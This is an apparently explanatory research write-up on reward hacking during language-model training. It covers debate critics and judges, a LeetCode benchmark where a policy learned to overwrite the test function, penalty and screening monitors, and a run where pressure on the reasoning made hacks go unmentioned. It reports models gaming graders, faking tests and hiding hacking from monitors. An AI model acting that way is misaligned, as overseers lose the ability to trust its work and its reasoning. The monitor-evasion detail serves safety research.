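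In an experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, another team trained Qwen3 debaters with an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge. The solver became more accurate during training, but the judge rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

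### Does the critic need training?

Kenton and colleagues believe the critic has to learn alongside the solver. Early runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without one. Two other ideas did worse than the judge alone. When the judge chose between two solutions instead of grading one, the policy hacked the judge faster. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

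Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got a different result without training any models. For each of 28 coding, logic and formal-proof problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every solution-critique pair. Instead of training the solver and the critic, the group selected the solutions and critiques with the best scores, much like the best-of-n sampling that Gao and colleagues studied.

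On coding problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy but raised the win rate. Adding a critic reversed this. But choosing the most effective critiques instead of random ones made no measurable difference, so an ordinary prompted critic seemed to be enough.

The results may not conflict. For each problem, best-of-n can only choose among solutions the model already writes. It can't teach a solver a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge, and a fixed critic would probably fail against that kind of trick. Arcadia Alignment says its method also can't detect small benefits, and that a trained critic may matter only once the solver has begun to exploit the fixed one.

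The judge also limits how much the critic can learn. Kenton and colleagues used the reference answers to train a critic to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and it did reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could find errors that it couldn't get the judge to recognise.

### Can any fixed source of reward survive?

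Every policy that Kenton and colleagues trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic learned to hack the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that "strong optimization against any fixed provider of reward", however intelligent the provider, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the training prevents this.

Much of the evidence from other experiments is consistent with this, including results from the Meta and Yale judges and the reward models that Gao and colleagues studied. In both cases, policies took longer to exploit larger graders but still did so.

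Kenton and colleagues also found a reason why exploits carry over so easily to new problems. When reference answers determined the reward, the policy earned much more on training problems than on new ones. The gap was much smaller when a judge determined the reward, and training on only a fifth of the problems widened it far less. A trick that fools the judge on one problem probably works on most others, while a mathematical method may help with only a few, so learning to persuade the judge generalises more easily than learning maths.

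The rule has counterexamples, at least over short runs. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the policy exploited nothing in 24 of 36 runs of 300 steps each. Zhou's judge, which solved each maths problem before seeing the policy's answer, accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. An answer key is also a fixed source of reward, and about the only way to exploit a correct one is to reach the right answer by bad reasoning. The rule therefore seems most plausible for judges that score an answer by how convincing it is, and least plausible for graders that can check the answer exactly.

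The rule is also hard to disprove. If a policy doesn't hack its judge, a defender of the rule can always say that the optimisation wasn't strong enough. A more useful version would predict how much longer a policy can train against a better judge before hacking it. If each improvement in the judge delays hacking by only a few hundred steps, developers need something like debate, but if a good judge holds up through any practical training run, they may not.

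Debate doesn't fully escape the rule, because its judge is fixed too and only the critic changes. When the researchers matched solvers and critics from different stages of training, the critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the run and the solver after about 40%. Accuracy stayed level from then on, which is encouraging. A critic that is still training might respond to a new trick, but these runs can't show whether it would do so in time.

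The accuracy tests all used problems with known answers. Essays and advice don't have known answers, and a persuasive critique of an essay may be much harder to tell from a sound one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose using a stronger judge in place of known answers on such tasks, but the invented refusals in the Meta and Yale study show how badly that check can fail.

### Flagging hacks during training

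A monitor can look for cheating instead of arguing against every answer, and let the developer act on its verdict. A 2025 benchmark compared several ways of doing this on 992 LeetCode problems, with Qwen3-4B as the policy. A program called run_tests() checked each solution. The prompt mentioned the program's name but didn't say that a solution could replace it by including its own version.

The original model tried this in 0.09% of its answers. After 80 to 100 steps of GRPO, cheating answers outnumbered correct ones in every run. The trained policy cheated in 79% of its answers on test problems, and in another 14% it solved the problem correctly but overwrote the tests anyway. Some of its replacement tests did nothing, while others printed the results without checking them.

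With 256 answers per step, a rate of 0.09% means about 0.23 attempts per step. The timing formula by Lyu and colleagues predicts the first exploitation at roughly step 1,300, more than ten times later than it happened. The model, task and training settings all differed from theirs, so this error is further reason not to rely on the formula outside the experiments it came from.

The researchers tried three interventions:

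- The penalty subtracted as much reward from a flagged answer as a correct solution earns.
- Screening removed flagged answers from the update, so the policy learned nothing from them in either direction.
- Inoculation prompting used no monitor. A prompt during training told the policy to pass the tests at any cost or to exploit loopholes, and the researchers removed it afterwards. The hope was that the policy would learn to cheat only when told to.

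They combined the penalty and screening with five monitors, with three training runs for each combination. One monitor was always right about which answers were cheating. Two were copies of it with enough verdicts reversed to make them 90% and 70% accurate. The fourth was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the fifth was an LLM judge, Claude Haiku 4.5.

With the exact monitor, the penalty kept cheating at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Both policies also solved more problems than one trained without the loophole, which the researchers couldn't explain. The probe was only about 80% accurate during training, but combining it with the penalty still stopped cheating entirely. When the probe was used for screening, the model still learned to cheat in one of three runs.

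The LLM judge was the weakest monitor. It caught 85% to 95% of the cheating answers, but its overall accuracy fell from 67% in a test before training to about 50% during training, so it must also have flagged many answers that weren't cheating. Some of these false alarms were probably correct solutions that overwrote the tests unnecessarily. With the penalty, the judge still kept the policy from learning to cheat, but with screening, it failed to do so in two of three runs. In both cases the policy learned noticeably less about programming than with the exact monitor or the probe.

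Across all monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four of 15 screening runs and one of 15 penalty runs. This suggests that penalties are safer, but if the two methods were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would happen about a third of the time. At the same monitor accuracy, policies trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3), probably because the penalty sometimes applied to good code.

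Inoculation prompting was unreliable. Some runs cheated little once the prompt was removed, while others had learned the exploit almost completely. The most protective prompt, which instructed the policy to care only about passing the tests and described the loophole in detail, also reduced programming performance the most.

### How big a penalty has to be

The one penalty run that failed used the 90% accurate monitor, and simple arithmetic shows why. A correct answer earned 3.0, plus 0.5 for proper formatting. A cheating answer that the monitor missed earned the same 3.5, and one that it caught lost 3.0 and kept 0.5. On average, cheating earned

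0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

while an honest but wrong answer earned 0.5. On problems that the policy could rarely solve, cheating was still the better bet.

If the monitor catches a share c of the cheating answers and the penalty is P, cheating earns 3.5 − cP on average. That is less than an honest failure earns only if P is greater than 3/c. A penalty of 3.0 is never enough, because even if the monitor catches every cheating answer, cheating earns 0.5, the same as an honest failure. With c = 0.9, the penalty has to exceed 3.33, and a penalty of 4.0 would lower the average for cheating to −0.1. A larger penalty also does more damage each time the monitor flags an honest answer.

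Chance still matters a lot. By the same arithmetic, the 70% accurate monitor should have been worse at preventing cheating, but cheating didn't break out in any of its three penalty runs.

Screening failed in a different way. Suppose the monitor misses 10 cheating answers in a batch of 256, or 4%. If it screens out 200 other answers, many of them honest, those 10 make up 18% of what remains, and nearly all the rest may be failed attempts with low rewards. In one run with the LLM judge, the policy's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much less accurate on long answers. The judge eventually screened out nearly everything, and almost all the answers that got through were cheating.

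The policy may have been learning to evade the monitor, as expected under the fixed-reward rule. In runs that ended in cheating, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points over training, while in the other runs it changed little. But too few runs ended in cheating to be sure, and the policy could also have drifted towards long answers for some other reason.

### When training puts pressure on the reasoning

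Training can also spoil the evidence that developers use to find cheating. A model often mentions a shortcut in its written reasoning before taking it. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on this reasoning.

Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who relied on those terms to track hacking would have wrongly concluded that it was becoming rarer.

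If those features are a good guide to the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start of training there were 126 at the end. By this estimate, silent hacks rose from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80.

Google's run was small and not part of any production model. In a similar run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the first run, although it comes from only two runs. A developer can still penalise a shortcut found in the final answer, as in the LeetCode benchmark, while hiding the reasoning from the grader.
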